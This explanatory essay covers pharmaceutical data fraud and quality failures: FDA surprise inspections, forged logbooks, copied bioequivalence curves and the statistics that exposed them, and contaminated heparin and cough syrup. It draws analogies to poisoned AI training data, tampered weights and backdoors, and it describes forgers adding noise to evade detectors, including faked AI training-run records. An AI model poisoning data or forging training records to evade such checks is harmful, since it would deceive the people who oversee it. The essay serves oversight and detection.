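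Ball also reports that drugs from Indian plants with announced inspections have more serious adverse events than drugs from similar American plants with unannounced inspections. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups differ in country as well as in whether inspections are announced.

Food inspections in Finland show a similar pattern. According to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, 16.2% of unannounced inspections but only 6.5% of announced ones received a C, the second-worst grade. The gap was widest for things that staff can fix the day before, such as untidy storage, dirty work clothes and an inspection report missing from the wall. In dairies, though, top grades were slightly more common in unannounced inspections.

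Surprise visits very probably find more than announced ones, though the 250% figure may overstate the difference.

### Unannounced inspections since 2025

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign plants generally. It makes about 3,000 foreign inspections a year, including those for food and medical devices. It had been finding serious deficiencies in foreign inspections more than twice as often as in domestic ones, even with advance warning to the plants.

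FDA made more surprise visits to drug plants in India and China in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. Two of the four inspections behind one batch of warning letters were unannounced, according to Eglovitch (2026), *FDA warns four firms in India and Germany for GMP, BIMO violations*. A surprise visit to a plant that makes injections and eye medicines ended with 10 observations (Business Standard, *Caplin Point Laboratories' arm receives Form 483 with 10 observations from USFDA*, 2026), while another surprise visit ended with none (Business Standard, *Alembic Pharma clears USFDA inspection at Vadodara bioequivalence facility*, 2026). Cases like these can't show whether the increase in surprise visits has made drugs safer.

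Staffing limits FDA's inspections. Sweeney (2025) counted 210 investigators in the agency's drug inspectorate, 20 of them in the group dedicated to foreign plants. Inspectors may also have to rely on the plant's staff to translate. FDA planned to test independent interpreters in China, but told GAO in July 2025 that it didn't have the resources to start.

Similar visits to AI developers would also create difficulties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a developer may need time to vet reviewers and set up secure devices for them, and might have to pause a large training run. It also suggests that surprise would add little where the evidence is hard to manipulate beforehand. By that reasoning, a reviewer could schedule a visit to compare a model's weights with a hash that an outsider already holds, but should arrive unannounced to check whether engineers follow the access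 rules.

### A logbook forged during the inspection

Firms can also falsify records after the inspectors arrive. In January 2026, an FDA investigator at a plant belonging to Dabur, an Indian consumer-goods company, asked for the usage logbook of a production line. Managers had said the line made only one product. The plant took several days to hand over the logbook, which looked new.

The investigator then found the original in the document room. It listed several other products sold in the United States that were missing from the copy, according to FDA's *Dabur India Limited* (2026). The omission mattered because residue from one product can contaminate the next, and Dabur had not validated its cleaning of that line. Medical Dialogues' *Bird Droppings, Missing Test Data, Fraudulent Records* dates the forgery to January 15, the fourth day of a five-day inspection.

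Dabur attributed the false logbook to "inadequate documentation controls" and poor oversight. FDA did not accept that the problem was merely procedural. The company recalled some products on June 2, and FDA blocked imports from the plant three days later.

The staff needed only a few days and a blank book, so a surprise visit would not have prevented this. Numbered logbooks, issued and counted by someone outside production, would have made it harder, as would a demand to see the book immediately. The investigator succeeded because the original still existed and he or she could walk around and look for it. For AI training runs, the nearest equivalent is a log that shows when entries are missing, with a copy kept where the developer's staff can't replace it.

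### Who is protected for reporting altered data or weights

Thakur could expect a reward for reporting the falsification. Most staff at AI developers are closer to the position of the Intas employee, who had no one to tell but a manager, although the law has begun to change.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through particular routes such as help with biological weapons. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the largest developers must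 also provide an anonymous internal channel.

This law covers reports of tampering with weights more clearly than reports of altered training data. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, so an employee who reports that the company ignores those protections is reporting a violation. A report of altered training data would qualify only if the alteration breached the framework in some other way or created a catastrophic risk. A backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products probably wouldn't do either.

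The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who cleans datasets might be the first to notice the alteration but not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting conduct they reasonably believed was illegal, but secretly altering training data is not always illegal.

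From August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, which matters because outside vendors produce much of the training data. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so a report that weights were left open to tampering should qualify. The Act explicitly requires safeguards against data poisoning only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so a report about a general-purpose model's data would have to allege some other violation. An engineer in San Francisco may also struggle to use European law against an American employer.

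There is no clear federal equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law, dangers to the public, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. A report that someone had altered weights without stealing them would be covered only if it counted as reporting a violation of federal law or a danger to the public.

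Existing reward programs could cover some cases. A developer that sold the government a model while lying about its training data might face a False Claims Act suit like Thakur's, and one that told investors the same lie might interest the SEC, which pays for tips that lead to large penalties. Neither program pays for reports of tampering unless someone was deceived about money.

These laws matter most when managers ordered the alteration or did not want to hear about it, as at Able and Ranbaxy. If a rogue engineer changes the weights, the developer is the victim and will normally want to know. If a stranger plants poisoned text on a website, no one inside the company may have anything to report.

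## Contract laboratories that copied test data, and the statistics that exposed them

The frauds at Able, Ranbaxy and Intas were discovered because somebody on site reported them or went looking. At four Indian contract laboratories, Panexcell, Synchron, Synapse and Raptim, the evidence was patterns in the results that real volunteers almost never produce. A reviewer in Maryland could find many of these patterns without visiting the laboratories.

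The copied results came from bioequivalence studies, which companies submit to get generic drugs approved. The CGMP rules for manufacturing plants don't cover this study data, although FDA applies the ALCOA test to it too. The fraud is relevant to other kinds of altered data because statistical analysis exposed it even where the paperwork was in order.

### What a bioequivalence study measures

A generic drug maker has to show that its version delivers the active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount as the original, but it doesn't have to prove again that the medicine works. It usually pays a contract research organisation to do the testing.

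The organisation recruits a few dozen healthy volunteers. Each takes the generic in one period and the original in another, in random order. Staff draw blood at perhaps 15 or 20 set times after each dose, and a laboratory measures how much drug is in the plasma, the liquid part of the blood. The concentrations, plotted against time, form a curve that rises as the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body clears it.

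The laboratory takes two figures from each curve, the peak concentration and the area under the curve, which reflects total exposure. It divides each volunteer's figure for the generic by the same volunteer's figure for the original, then averages the ratios so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. The 90% confidence interval around the average must usually lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

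### Halves that fail and a whole that passes

A Panexcell study with 24 volunteers passed as a whole. FDA asked the firm to analyse the first 12 and last 12 volunteers separately, and the two halves failed in opposite directions. FDA got the same result at Synchron with 72 volunteers.

| Laboratory and volunteers | Peak, generic as % of original | 90% confidence interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
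| Panexcell, 1–12 | 71% | 65–78% | No |
| Panexcell, 13–24 | 142% | 124–162% | No |
| Panexcell, all 24 | 101% | 87–116% | Yes |
| Synchron, 1–41 | 136% | 116–159% | No |
| Synchron, 42–72 | 74% | 61–89% | No |
| Synchron, all 72 | 104% | 90–119% | Yes |

(FDA's prose has the direction of the Panexcell split backwards. It uses almost the same sentence about Synchron, where it is right.)

A volunteer's number shouldn't affect how the volunteer absorbs a tablet, so something else changed at the midpoint. *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2024) lists tricks that laboratories have used, including one that could produce this pattern. The laboratory analyses the first volunteers' blood early, sees that the generic is going to fail, and swaps the labels for the generic and the original in later volunteers, which inverts the ratio. Panexcell's 71% would become 140%, and the ratio in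 its second half was 142%. Synchron's 136% would become 74%, the same as the ratio in its second half. The areas under the curves don't match as closely, so the arithmetic only suggests a label swap. FDA concluded that both firms had submitted falsified data but did not establish exactly how they made it.

*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (2021) describes how a laboratory can go further and analyse the first volunteers' blood again under later volunteers' numbers. This produces pairs of nearly identical drug concentration curves. FDA found such pairs in a second Panexcell study, and then found split populations, matching curves or both in eleven more studies.

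Panexcell replied that the drug in the first study was highly variable, that chance can put unusual people in one group, and that an unknown interaction between the formulation and the volunteers might be responsible. FDA answered that high variability should scatter results throughout a study, not make them change direction halfway. The firm also removed the volunteers with suspicious data from most of the other studies and recalculated the results. FDA gave the recalculations no weight because they didn't explain how the suspicious data arose.

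FDA based its case on the numbers in Panexcell's studies and on the firm's failure to explain them. It cited no document showing what the staff had done. One odd study would have been weak evidence, but thirteen are much harder to attribute to chance.

### Synchron's list of pairs

FDA inspectors who visited Synchron in November 2019 identified 16 pairs of volunteers with nearly identical curves in the 72-person study. Each pair had one volunteer from the first group and one from the second. If the similarities had been coincidental, about half the pairs should have been within a single group.

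The inspectors then found a loose notebook that listed volunteers in pairs, and it matched 14 of the 16. The last pair was marked "B.F.", which Synchron said probably meant a batch failure. The submitted data contained exactly one batch failure, in the run that analysed those two volunteers' samples.

Synchron later said that the man in charge of the freezers had used the notebook to track pre-dose samples that needed retesting. FDA checked this against the freezer records. Samples from 66 volunteers had needed retesting, but the page listed only 28 volunteers, and the man had not fetched the samples for 13 of those 28. Synchron also gave no reason for writing the numbers in pairs.

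Synchron also argued that the paired curves differed noticeably. FDA checked them against Synchron's own rule for repeat tests, under which two measurements of one sample agree if they are within 20% of each other. Most of the points in each of the 16 pairs met that rule. Synchron then cited four more of its studies with split populations as evidence that such splits occur naturally. FDA had already flagged all four, and had found no such split in other laboratories' studies of the same drugs.

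FDA accepted that Synchron's study records were complete, but objected that complete records can't make data valid if the blood in the tube came from the wrong person. Synchron also cited the inspections it had passed by several regulators in its defence. Inspectors who mainly check whether records agree with one another could easily have missed a swapped blood sample.

Synchron removed spiral notebooks from its analytical department as a corrective measure. This dealt with the uncontrolled paperwork, but if the company had done it before the inspection, the inspectors would not have had their best evidence.

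### Synapse's own software found the overlaps

FDA wrote to Synapse in February 2024 about anomalies in five studies. Synapse ran its in-house program for finding overlapping curves, and the results mostly matched FDA's findings. The program flagged the same overlaps in one study, and three of the four pairs that FDA had given as examples in another.

Synapse reanalysed the first of these studies in five ways instead of explaining the overlaps. It left out different volunteers, split the study in two or restored earlier values. Most versions still passed, and Synapse argued that it therefore had no need to manipulate anything. FDA replied that the reanalyses did not explain how the curves came to match.

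Choosing which time points to compare can make two copies look different. Synapse disputed the fourth pair in the other study by citing gaps of 74% at the first measurable time point and 183% at the last. The last values were too low for the method to measure reliably, and at 13 of the 15 remaining time points the two sets of values were within 20% of each other.

Synapse also had a motive in that study. It had replaced some volunteers' valid results with results from a repeat run, and the study would have failed without the substitution. Synapse blamed a processing error in the original run, but that error would have had to spoil those volunteers' samples taken around peak drug concentration while sparing the ones taken as the drug cleared. It would also have had to affect one person's samples but not another's in the same run. The substitution closely resembled the retesting at Able, except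 that Synapse reported and defended it.

### Raptim and the skin donors

For some drugs applied to the skin, a laboratory can test a generic on donated human skin instead of on volunteers. It cuts each donor's skin into pieces, applies the generic to some and the original to others, and measures how much drug passes through over time. Raptim used 20 pieces per donor.

FDA (2025) compared two studies that Raptim ran about a month apart for different companies. Eight donors in one study had nearly the same curves as eight different donors in the other, across many separate pieces of skin. A second pair of studies showed the same pattern. FDA concluded that Raptim had apparently reused or re-measured skin from a donor whose results it already knew, and recorded it in another study as a different donor's.

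Raptim argued that well-controlled experiments can give very similar curves. But pieces of skin from a single donor varied widely, as skin normally does. It would be strange for a piece of one donor's skin to match another donor's in a different study more closely than it matched the piece cut next to it.

Raptim also hired an outside auditor, who found no evidence of reuse in the studies examined. FDA was not persuaded, because it wouldn't expect a firm to record how it faked its data. Even an honest and thorough audit of the records can miss this kind of fraud.

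Neither of the two companies that paid for the studies could have noticed the overlap from its own data, but FDA could because it had both sets.

### How an overlap check works

A program can compare every volunteer with every other one. Suppose 60 volunteers take the same drug and the laboratory measures each one at six time points. The numbers in this example are invented, and the table shows three of the volunteers.

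| Hours after dose | Volunteer 7 | Volunteer 41 | Volunteer 23 | Gap, 7 and 41 | Gap, 7 and 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 43 | 15 | 7% | 91% |
| 1 | 118 | 112 | 60 | 5% | 65% |
| 2 | 205 | 198 | 170 | 3% | 19% |
| 4 | 150 | 157 | 210 | 5% | 33% |
| 8 | 62 | 60 | 95 | 3% | 42% |
| 12 | 25 | 27 | 44 | 8% | 55% |

For each pair of volunteers at each time point, the program divides the difference between their two concentrations by the average of the two. It then combines the results into one score, such as the number of time points at which the difference is within 20%. Volunteers 7 and 41 score six out of six, and volunteers 7 and 23 score one. The program ranks all the pairs by score, and a person looks at the curves of the closest pairs.

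The similarity between volunteers 7 and 41 could be a coincidence, because sixty people make 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs. If one honest pair in a thousand is this similar, an entirely honest study will contain about two such pairs. Scheibner, who was one of the inspectors at both Synchron and Raptim, tells laboratories in *Analytical Data Integrity* that one matching pair could be a coincidence, but 18 pairs need an explanation. That explanation might still be innocent, such as a documented mix-up of tubes.

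To set a threshold, an analyst has to know how similar genuine curves get, and the best guide is other laboratories' studies of the same drug. The analyst scores those studies in the same way, notes the closest pair in each, and picks a threshold that only, say, one genuine study in twenty would cross. Because each study has 1,770 pairs, only about one genuine pair in 35,000 would reach that threshold. The threshold won't suit every drug, because a drug that everyone absorbs in much the same way produces more closely matching pairs than one whose curve has several peaks.

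The analyst also needs to know how closely a true copy matches, since measuring the same blood twice never gives exactly the same numbers. A threshold that doesn't allow for this variation will miss real copies. Laboratories already re-measure some individual samples, but Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024), in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool*, re-measured volunteers' entire curves. With a suitable scoring method, the repeat measurements resembled the originals more closely than unrelated curves resembled each other. The researchers call this a moderate first step because there is still no formal test for copied curves.

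The chances of a match at each time can be multiplied only if the times are independent, and they aren't. Someone with a lot of drug in the blood after two hours will probably still have a lot after three, so two people who match at one time are likely to match at the next. Suppose that two unrelated people have a one-in-five chance of having drug levels within 20% of each other at any given time. Multiplying across 15 times gives odds of one in 30 billion that they match at all of them. But if the 15 measurements carry only as much independent information as four would, the odds are one in 625, and a study with 1,770 pairs should contain about three matches even if no data were copied.

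### The screening programs and their false alarms

Several programs do this sort of work, including FDA's DABERS. Anders Fuglsang, the first of the three researchers who tried re-measuring curves, published two: Buster, which looks for trends in the course of a study, and SaToWIB, which ranks pairs of curves by similarity. Schütz lists all three among the regulators' tools, along with his own firm's FraudDetection. FraudDetection also recalculates whether the study would pass after each additional volunteer, which can show where a failing study began to recover.

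Nobody seems to know how often these programs would flag a genuine study, because a false-alarm rate can't be measured without an agreed threshold. Schütz calls the methods exploratory and the judgments subjective. He quotes FDA's description of DABERS, in which the agency acknowledges that there are no practical guidelines on how similar two people's curves can be before the data stop being credible. FDA proposed using machine learning to address this.

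Differences between groups of volunteers can mislead too. Synapse gave an iron product to volunteers in four groups, a few days apart. Total exposure from the generic was 18%, 36% and 22% higher than from the original in the first three groups and 17% lower in the fourth, and the study passed only once the fourth group was included. Schütz warns that groups can differ by chance and that such a difference shouldn't count as a sign of manipulation. A test at the usual 5% level will flag one honest study in twenty. FDA put the probability of differences like Synapse's at less than one in 10,000, which makes them harder to attribute to chance, though a regulator that screens thousands of studies will occasionally see such unlikely results in honest ones.

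FDA therefore uses the programs to decide where to look more closely. Ren (2026) writes in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* that after a program flags something, reviewers can request a for-cause inspection, ask the applicant for an explanation, examine the laboratory's repeat tests, and compare the study with others of the same drug done elsewhere. In one case, they noticed that products had failed in larger studies at another laboratory and then passed in smaller ones at the suspect site. They would have expected the opposite, because an equivalent product normally has a better chance of passing in a larger study.

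### What the reviewers had to have

To detect the copying, reviewers needed every volunteer's concentration at every time point, listed in volunteer order. If Panexcell had sent only the combined result for all 24 volunteers, FDA would have seen a study that passed.

They also needed the laboratory's unadjusted measurements. Because blood already contains iron, Synapse subtracted each person's starting level, then argued that one pair of curves differed by as much as 600%. In the measured concentrations, the same gap was 18%. Subtracting a large starting level leaves small numbers, so the same absolute difference becomes a much larger percentage.

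The data have to be in a common format as well, or nobody will compare hundreds of studies. Bai (2025) describes how FDA has been moving its bioequivalence reviews to standardised, machine-readable data since 2022. Somebody also has to hold data from more than one customer, as FDA did with Raptim. A company that buys training data for an AI model could run similar checks for copied work if the vendor hands over individual records.

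Drug companies could do some of this checking before they apply for approval. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* holds them responsible for the integrity of their own studies, whoever carried them out. Schütz advises them to demand the full data from the laboratory and screen it before submission. For many of Panexcell's and Synchron's customers, screening would have cost less than the consequences of relying on those laboratories' data.

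### What it cost the laboratories' customers

In September 2021 FDA rejected all study data from Panexcell and Synchron, including studies in which nobody had found anything wrong, because it saw no reason to trust the remaining data from a firm that had created false data. It rejected all of Synapse's data in June 2024. In March 2025 it rejected only Raptim's laboratory studies, though it still had concerns about the firm's studies on volunteers.

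The affected drugs stayed on the market, but FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity Violations* explains that the agency changed their rating to "BX", meaning that the data are insufficient to show equivalence. Doctors can still prescribe a BX drug, but FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute it automatically for the brand-name product, which is how generics get most of their sales. The companies had 30 days to say whether they would repeat the studies elsewhere or withdraw the drug. Pink Sheet's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reported that more than 100 applications involving the first two laboratories were downgraded, and possibly as many as 200.

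In Europe, drugs can lose their authorisation altogether. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed Synapse's work at Spain's request and recommended suspending most of the medicines Synapse had tested for European companies. According to EMA's *Synapse*, national authorities could keep a critical medicine available while its maker produced new data. Fuglsang and colleagues attribute hundreds of lost authorisations to duplicate curves.

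FDA said in 2021 that it had found no signals of serious safety risks from the drugs tested at Panexcell and Synchron. This is only mildly reassuring, because if a generic delivers somewhat less of a drug than it should, some patients will do worse, but their doctors will probably blame the illness.

### Forgers who add noise

All four laboratories left clumsy traces. A forger who copies a curve and changes each value by a random 30% or so will defeat a check for gaps under 20%, and one who makes the changes gradually will avoid a sudden split at the midpoint. Schütz calls this an arms race. Fuglsang's and Schütz's methods are public, so forgers can learn what the programs look for.

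A laboratory can also manipulate results without copying data, by changing how much plasma it tests. FDA became suspicious of results from the later volunteers in a study of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner. Its investigators collected 2,392 stored plasma samples from the laboratory's clinical site, and its chemists measured them again. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO* (2025) compares the two sets of results and concludes that somebody had probably changed the volume of plasma tested to lower the generic's peak concentration relative to the original's. Using less plasma than the method assumes gives a lower reading, and the curve still has a natural shape and comes from the right person. Suspicious numbers prompted the investigation, but FDA needed the stored samples to work out what had happened.

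Entirely invented data can be even harder to spot. *SciCheck* (2026) examines faked records of AI training runs. The forger extended genuine statistics with noise of a natural size, and the detectors rated a fake run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

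## Contaminated heparin and cough syrup: bad ingredients with good paperwork

A laboratory can keep honest records and still release a dangerous drug if an ingredient is bad and the test can't detect the fault. This happened with heparin, a blood thinner, in 2007 and 2008. In a series of cough syrup poisonings before and since, a good test existed, but the syrup makers mostly didn't run it. They trusted the seller's certificate of analysis, which lists a batch's test results. Both cases are closer to data poisoning than the fraud at Able or Ranbaxy was, because somebody upstream supplied bad material and people downstream recorded it as good.

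### A substitute that passed the heparin test

Doctors use heparin to stop blood from clotting, for instance during heart surgery and dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. It is a mixture of many similar sugar chains, which makes it hard to define chemically, and until 2008 the official US standard relied largely on a test of how much a sample slowed clotting compared with a reference sample of known strength.

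This detects simple dilution. If a seller replaces a fifth of the heparin with table sugar, the lot loses about a fifth of its strength and will probably fail. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the flaw was assuming any adulterated lot would be weaker.

Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) is a chemically altered form of chondroitin sulfate, an arthritis supplement. Like heparin, it slows clotting, so a batch of heparin that contained it could still reach the required strength. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) reports that OSCS cost almost 100 times less to make than heparin, and that one industry insider estimated the sellers' profit at $1 million to $3 million.

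Nobody has established who added the OSCS, or proved that they chose it to beat the test. But OSCS probably doesn't occur in nature, so accidental contamination is hard to explain. Some researchers suggested that it formed from a by-product of heparin production, but others tested such by-products and thought this unlikely. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* compares crude and finished heparin and concludes that somebody added the contaminants deliberately at an early stage. Anyone who knows what a test measures can look for cheap material that passes it, just as someone who knows how a developer filters training data can write text that gets through.

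Pig disease had cut the supply of heparin, and its price more than doubled between May and November 2007. This can't fully explain the contamination, because companies found contaminated crude heparin in stored samples from as early as May 2006. The shortage may have encouraged sellers to add more of the contaminant.

### How the contamination came to light

FDA received the first reports on January 4, 2008. Dialysis patients' blood pressure had dropped suddenly, and some felt sick or struggled to breathe, often within half an hour of a dose. Investigators first suspected a medical device. Within days, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) linked the reactions to heparin from Baxter Healthcare, which supplied about half the US market.

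CDC researchers then compared 21 dialysis centers that had reported reactions with 23 that hadn't. All 21 had used Baxter's heparin, compared with one of the 23, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Of the 54 reactions for which the researchers knew the lot, 52 followed the use of heparin from a contaminated lot.

Baxter recalled nine lots on January 17 and soon wanted to recall nearly all its heparin. FDA had it wait three weeks, until the agency was sure the other big supplier could cover the shortfall. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review of the agency's response, describes how doctors were advised in the meantime to use the lowest necessary dose and give it slowly.

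Standard laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the suspect lots, so FDA and outside scientists turned to other methods. Nuclear magnetic resonance puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and records radio signals from its hydrogen atoms. These signals vary with the surrounding atoms, and contaminated heparin gave one that pure heparin does not. Capillary electrophoresis uses a voltage to pull molecules along a thin tube, separating them mainly by charge and size, and OSCS formed a separate peak. FDA published both tests on March 6 and named the contaminant on March 17, ten weeks after the first report.

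Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug center, told Congress in April that the evidence linking OSCS to the reactions had just appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Hospitalist reports that researchers for the *New England Journal* paper examined 29 lots without knowing which had been linked to reactions by doctors. All 13 suspect lots contained OSCS, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*. When the researchers added contaminated heparin to human plasma, it activated an enzyme that releases bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure.

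Patients' reactions were not a reliable sign of contamination, though. By March 2008 at least ten countries had found OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany had seen an increase in reactions. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* describes a Brazilian hospital where patients received heparin containing about 5% OSCS and had no such reactions. One researcher told GAO that American doctors tend to inject a large dose at once, which makes a dangerous fall in blood pressure more likely. The contamination went unnoticed for 20 months, and it might have gone unnoticed for longer if they had given the drug more slowly.

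### How many people died

*Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa* reports 81 deaths and 785 serious reactions. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* reports more than 100 deaths in North America alone, and RAPS (2020) gives a similar figure for Americans. None of these figures is a count of deaths known to have been caused by OSCS.

The evidence is mainly reports to FDA about patients who died after receiving heparin. FDA's staff analysed 94 of them and judged that heparin was the "probable or likely" cause of three deaths, but even in those cases they didn't know whether the heparin was contaminated. GAO reviewed the same 94 reports and found lot numbers in only 13.

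GAO's monthly figures allow a rough check. From February to October 2007, FDA's database has about 11 deaths a month among patients given heparin. From November to March it has 197, about 140 more than the earlier rate would produce. Some of those are duplicates, and publicity probably led doctors to report deaths they would otherwise have blamed on the patient's illness. But doctors don't have to report deaths at all, so others may be missing. The contamination very probably killed people, but the number could be anywhere from a handful to well over a hundred.

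### The plant that FDA had not inspected

Small workshops in Chinese villages extracted crude heparin from pig intestines. Traders called consolidators bought it, mixed batches from different workshops and sold the mixture to plants that purified it. One of these plants, Changzhou SPL, supplied Baxter.

FDA approved Changzhou SPL as a supplier without inspecting it, because staff entering data had confused its name with that of a plant the agency had already inspected. Baxter began buying from it in 2004 but didn't audit it until 2007. According to testimony in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Heparin Disaster*, that audit took a day. China's drug regulator probably didn't oversee the plant either, because China classed it as a chemical factory.

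FDA inspected the plant in February 2008. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) reports that the plant had bought crude heparin from a workshop its own staff had rated unacceptable and used it in lots shipped to the United States. The plant had also set no proper limits on impurities. Its managers cited industry guidance that a full impurity profile is not normally necessary for ingredients from animal tissue. FDA replied that the plant still needed limits and had to test every batch against them.

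Woodcock argued that an inspection in 2004 would not have prevented the contamination, because it apparently began much later and deliberate adulteration is hard to spot on a visit. FDA had also traced OSCS to 12 Chinese companies, so fixing one plant would probably have changed little. She was defending her own agency's mistake, but the argument is mostly sound. An inspector in 2004 might have found the weak checks on suppliers, but the plant would still have used the same clotting test as everyone else.

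FDA never found the source of the contamination. It had inspected no Chinese heparin firm between May 2006 and the end of 2007, while contaminated material was spreading. When its inspectors did visit two consolidators, neither gave them full access, and one refused to show them its laboratory or records. FDA classified both visits as needing no action. The Chinese government denied that the contamination had happened in China and would not let FDA conduct a criminal investigation there. It also sealed some companies' heparin stocks, so at least one company could not work out which of its suppliers were responsible.

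One manufacturer seems to have avoided the contamination. A letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2008) credits a system the company developed in 2003 to trace its crude heparin. But the company was also already running one of the two tests that FDA later required, so either the tracing or the test could have kept the contaminated material out.

### Tests that measure different properties

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets the official standards for drugs, took only three months to add nuclear magnetic resonance and capillary electrophoresis to its requirements for heparin. Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016), who include staff of FDA, USP and Baxter, describe two later rounds of changes in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*.

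In 2009 USP replaced the clotting test with one that OSCS doesn't interfere with. The new test measures how well a sample helps a protein in the blood block two clotting enzymes, which is how heparin works. USP also replaced capillary electrophoresis with a form of liquid chromatography that was more convenient for factory laboratories and can detect OSCS at 0.1% of a sample's weight. The contaminated heparin that the *New England Journal* researchers tested on plasma contained 19.3% OSCS. In 2014 USP added limits on the size of the molecules in heparin.

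| Test | What it measures | Why it is harder to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Original clotting test | Overall effect on clotting | Any substance that slows clotting can contribute |
| Enzyme test | Clotting activity through heparin's own mechanism | A substitute has to act in the same way |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | Chemical structure | Foreign molecules give their own signals |
| Liquid chromatography | Mainly electric charge | OSCS separates from heparin |
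| Molecular weight test | Size of the chains | The mix of sizes has to match heparin's |

An adulterator now has to find a substance that matches heparin in all these respects and is cheap enough to be profitable. A second clotting test would have added much less protection, because OSCS could have passed both tests for the same reason.

The resonance test also offers some protection against substitutes that nobody has thought of. USP worried that factory technicians would struggle to interpret a full set of signals, so its experts simplified the job. The technician confirms that heparin's five main groups of signals are present, then checks that certain other regions are empty. A signal in one of those regions is suspicious even if the technician can't identify it. This matters because researchers found at least one other oversulfated contaminant in crude heparin besides OSCS, and the next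 adulterator is unlikely to use one that every laboratory looks for.

Chemists had used nuclear magnetic resonance for decades before 2007. The official standard didn't require it for heparin until contaminated batches had harmed patients, presumably because few people had considered that someone might add a substance that would pass the clotting test.

### Panama and the missing manufacturer

Diethylene glycol is an industrial solvent that can destroy the kidneys. It is a clear, sweet, syrupy liquid, much like the glycerin and propylene glycol that manufacturers use to dissolve the drugs in syrups, but it is usually cheaper. In 1937 an American company used it in a liquid antibiotic and killed about 100 people, which led Congress to pass the drug law that FDA still enforces. In the 1990s diethylene glycol killed children in Haiti, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Argentina and India.

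Adulterators often know enough chemistry to get their material past most quality checks, according to *Simplified Assay Diethylene Glycol Ethylene Glycol*. In the 2006 Panama case, they hardly needed that knowledge. A Chinese factory had sold 46 barrels of supposed glycerin with a certificate that gave its purity as 99.5%. A Beijing trading company replaced the factory's name on the certificate with its own and sold the barrels to a trader in Barcelona. The Barcelona trader also put its own name on the certificate, then sold the barrels to an importer in Panama, which supplied a government laboratory.

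By then, nobody could tell from the paperwork who had made the liquid. None of the three traders had tested it. The laboratory relied on the certificate, did not run a test that would have found diethylene glycol, and mixed the liquid into about 260,000 bottles of medicine.

Doctors noticed a cluster of patients with kidney failure and, in many cases, paralysis. Investigators first suspected lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that many of the patients took. Lisinopril can cause a cough, and the patients had been taking the syrup to treat it. By May 2007 the authorities had confirmed 100 deaths, and families had reported 365.

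If the factory's name had stayed on the certificate, a careful buyer could have found out that the factory had no approval to make drug ingredients. But the purity figure was false from the beginning, and each trader repeated it. The buyer in Panama had a document from an established supplier, but it contained only the original seller's claim. A digital signature could have shown that the claim came from the factory but not that it was true, and a signature on a model file has the same limitation.

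### Testing on receipt

US drug makers already had to test the identity of each lot of an ingredient themselves. But a simple identity test can miss diethylene glycol in glycerin, because most of the liquid may still be glycerin. After the poisonings in Panama, FDA urged manufacturers to check every container of every lot for diethylene glycol before using it. Gas chromatography, which vaporises a sample and separates its components, can detect it.

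USP then added a limit of 0.1% to the official identity test for glycerin, which manufacturers have to run themselves and can't replace with a supplier's certificate. In 2023 FDA extended its guidance to cover propylene glycol and several other high-risk ingredients, as well as ethylene glycol, a closely related poison.

Testing every container protects against a supplier who puts good liquid in one drum and industrial solvent in the next. It also spares the buyer from having to trace the whole trading chain, which is often impossible. But some manufacturers still trust certificates instead of testing. RAPS reports that in January 2020 FDA put an Indian maker of hygiene products on an import alert, then faulted it for relying on suppliers' certificates for active ingredients without checking that the suppliers' results were reliable.

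The worst outbreaks of recent years were outside the United States:

| Outbreak | Children who died | Where testing failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gambia, 2022 | About 70 | Indian inspectors reported that the syrup maker had not tested its propylene glycol for the two poisons |
| Indonesia, 2022 | More than 200 | A syrup maker relied on its supplier's certificates |
| Uzbekistan, 2022 | 68 | Prosecutors said that the importers had bribed officials to skip mandatory tests |
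| India, 2025 | At least 26 | The syrup maker used solvent from a chemical trader without testing it |

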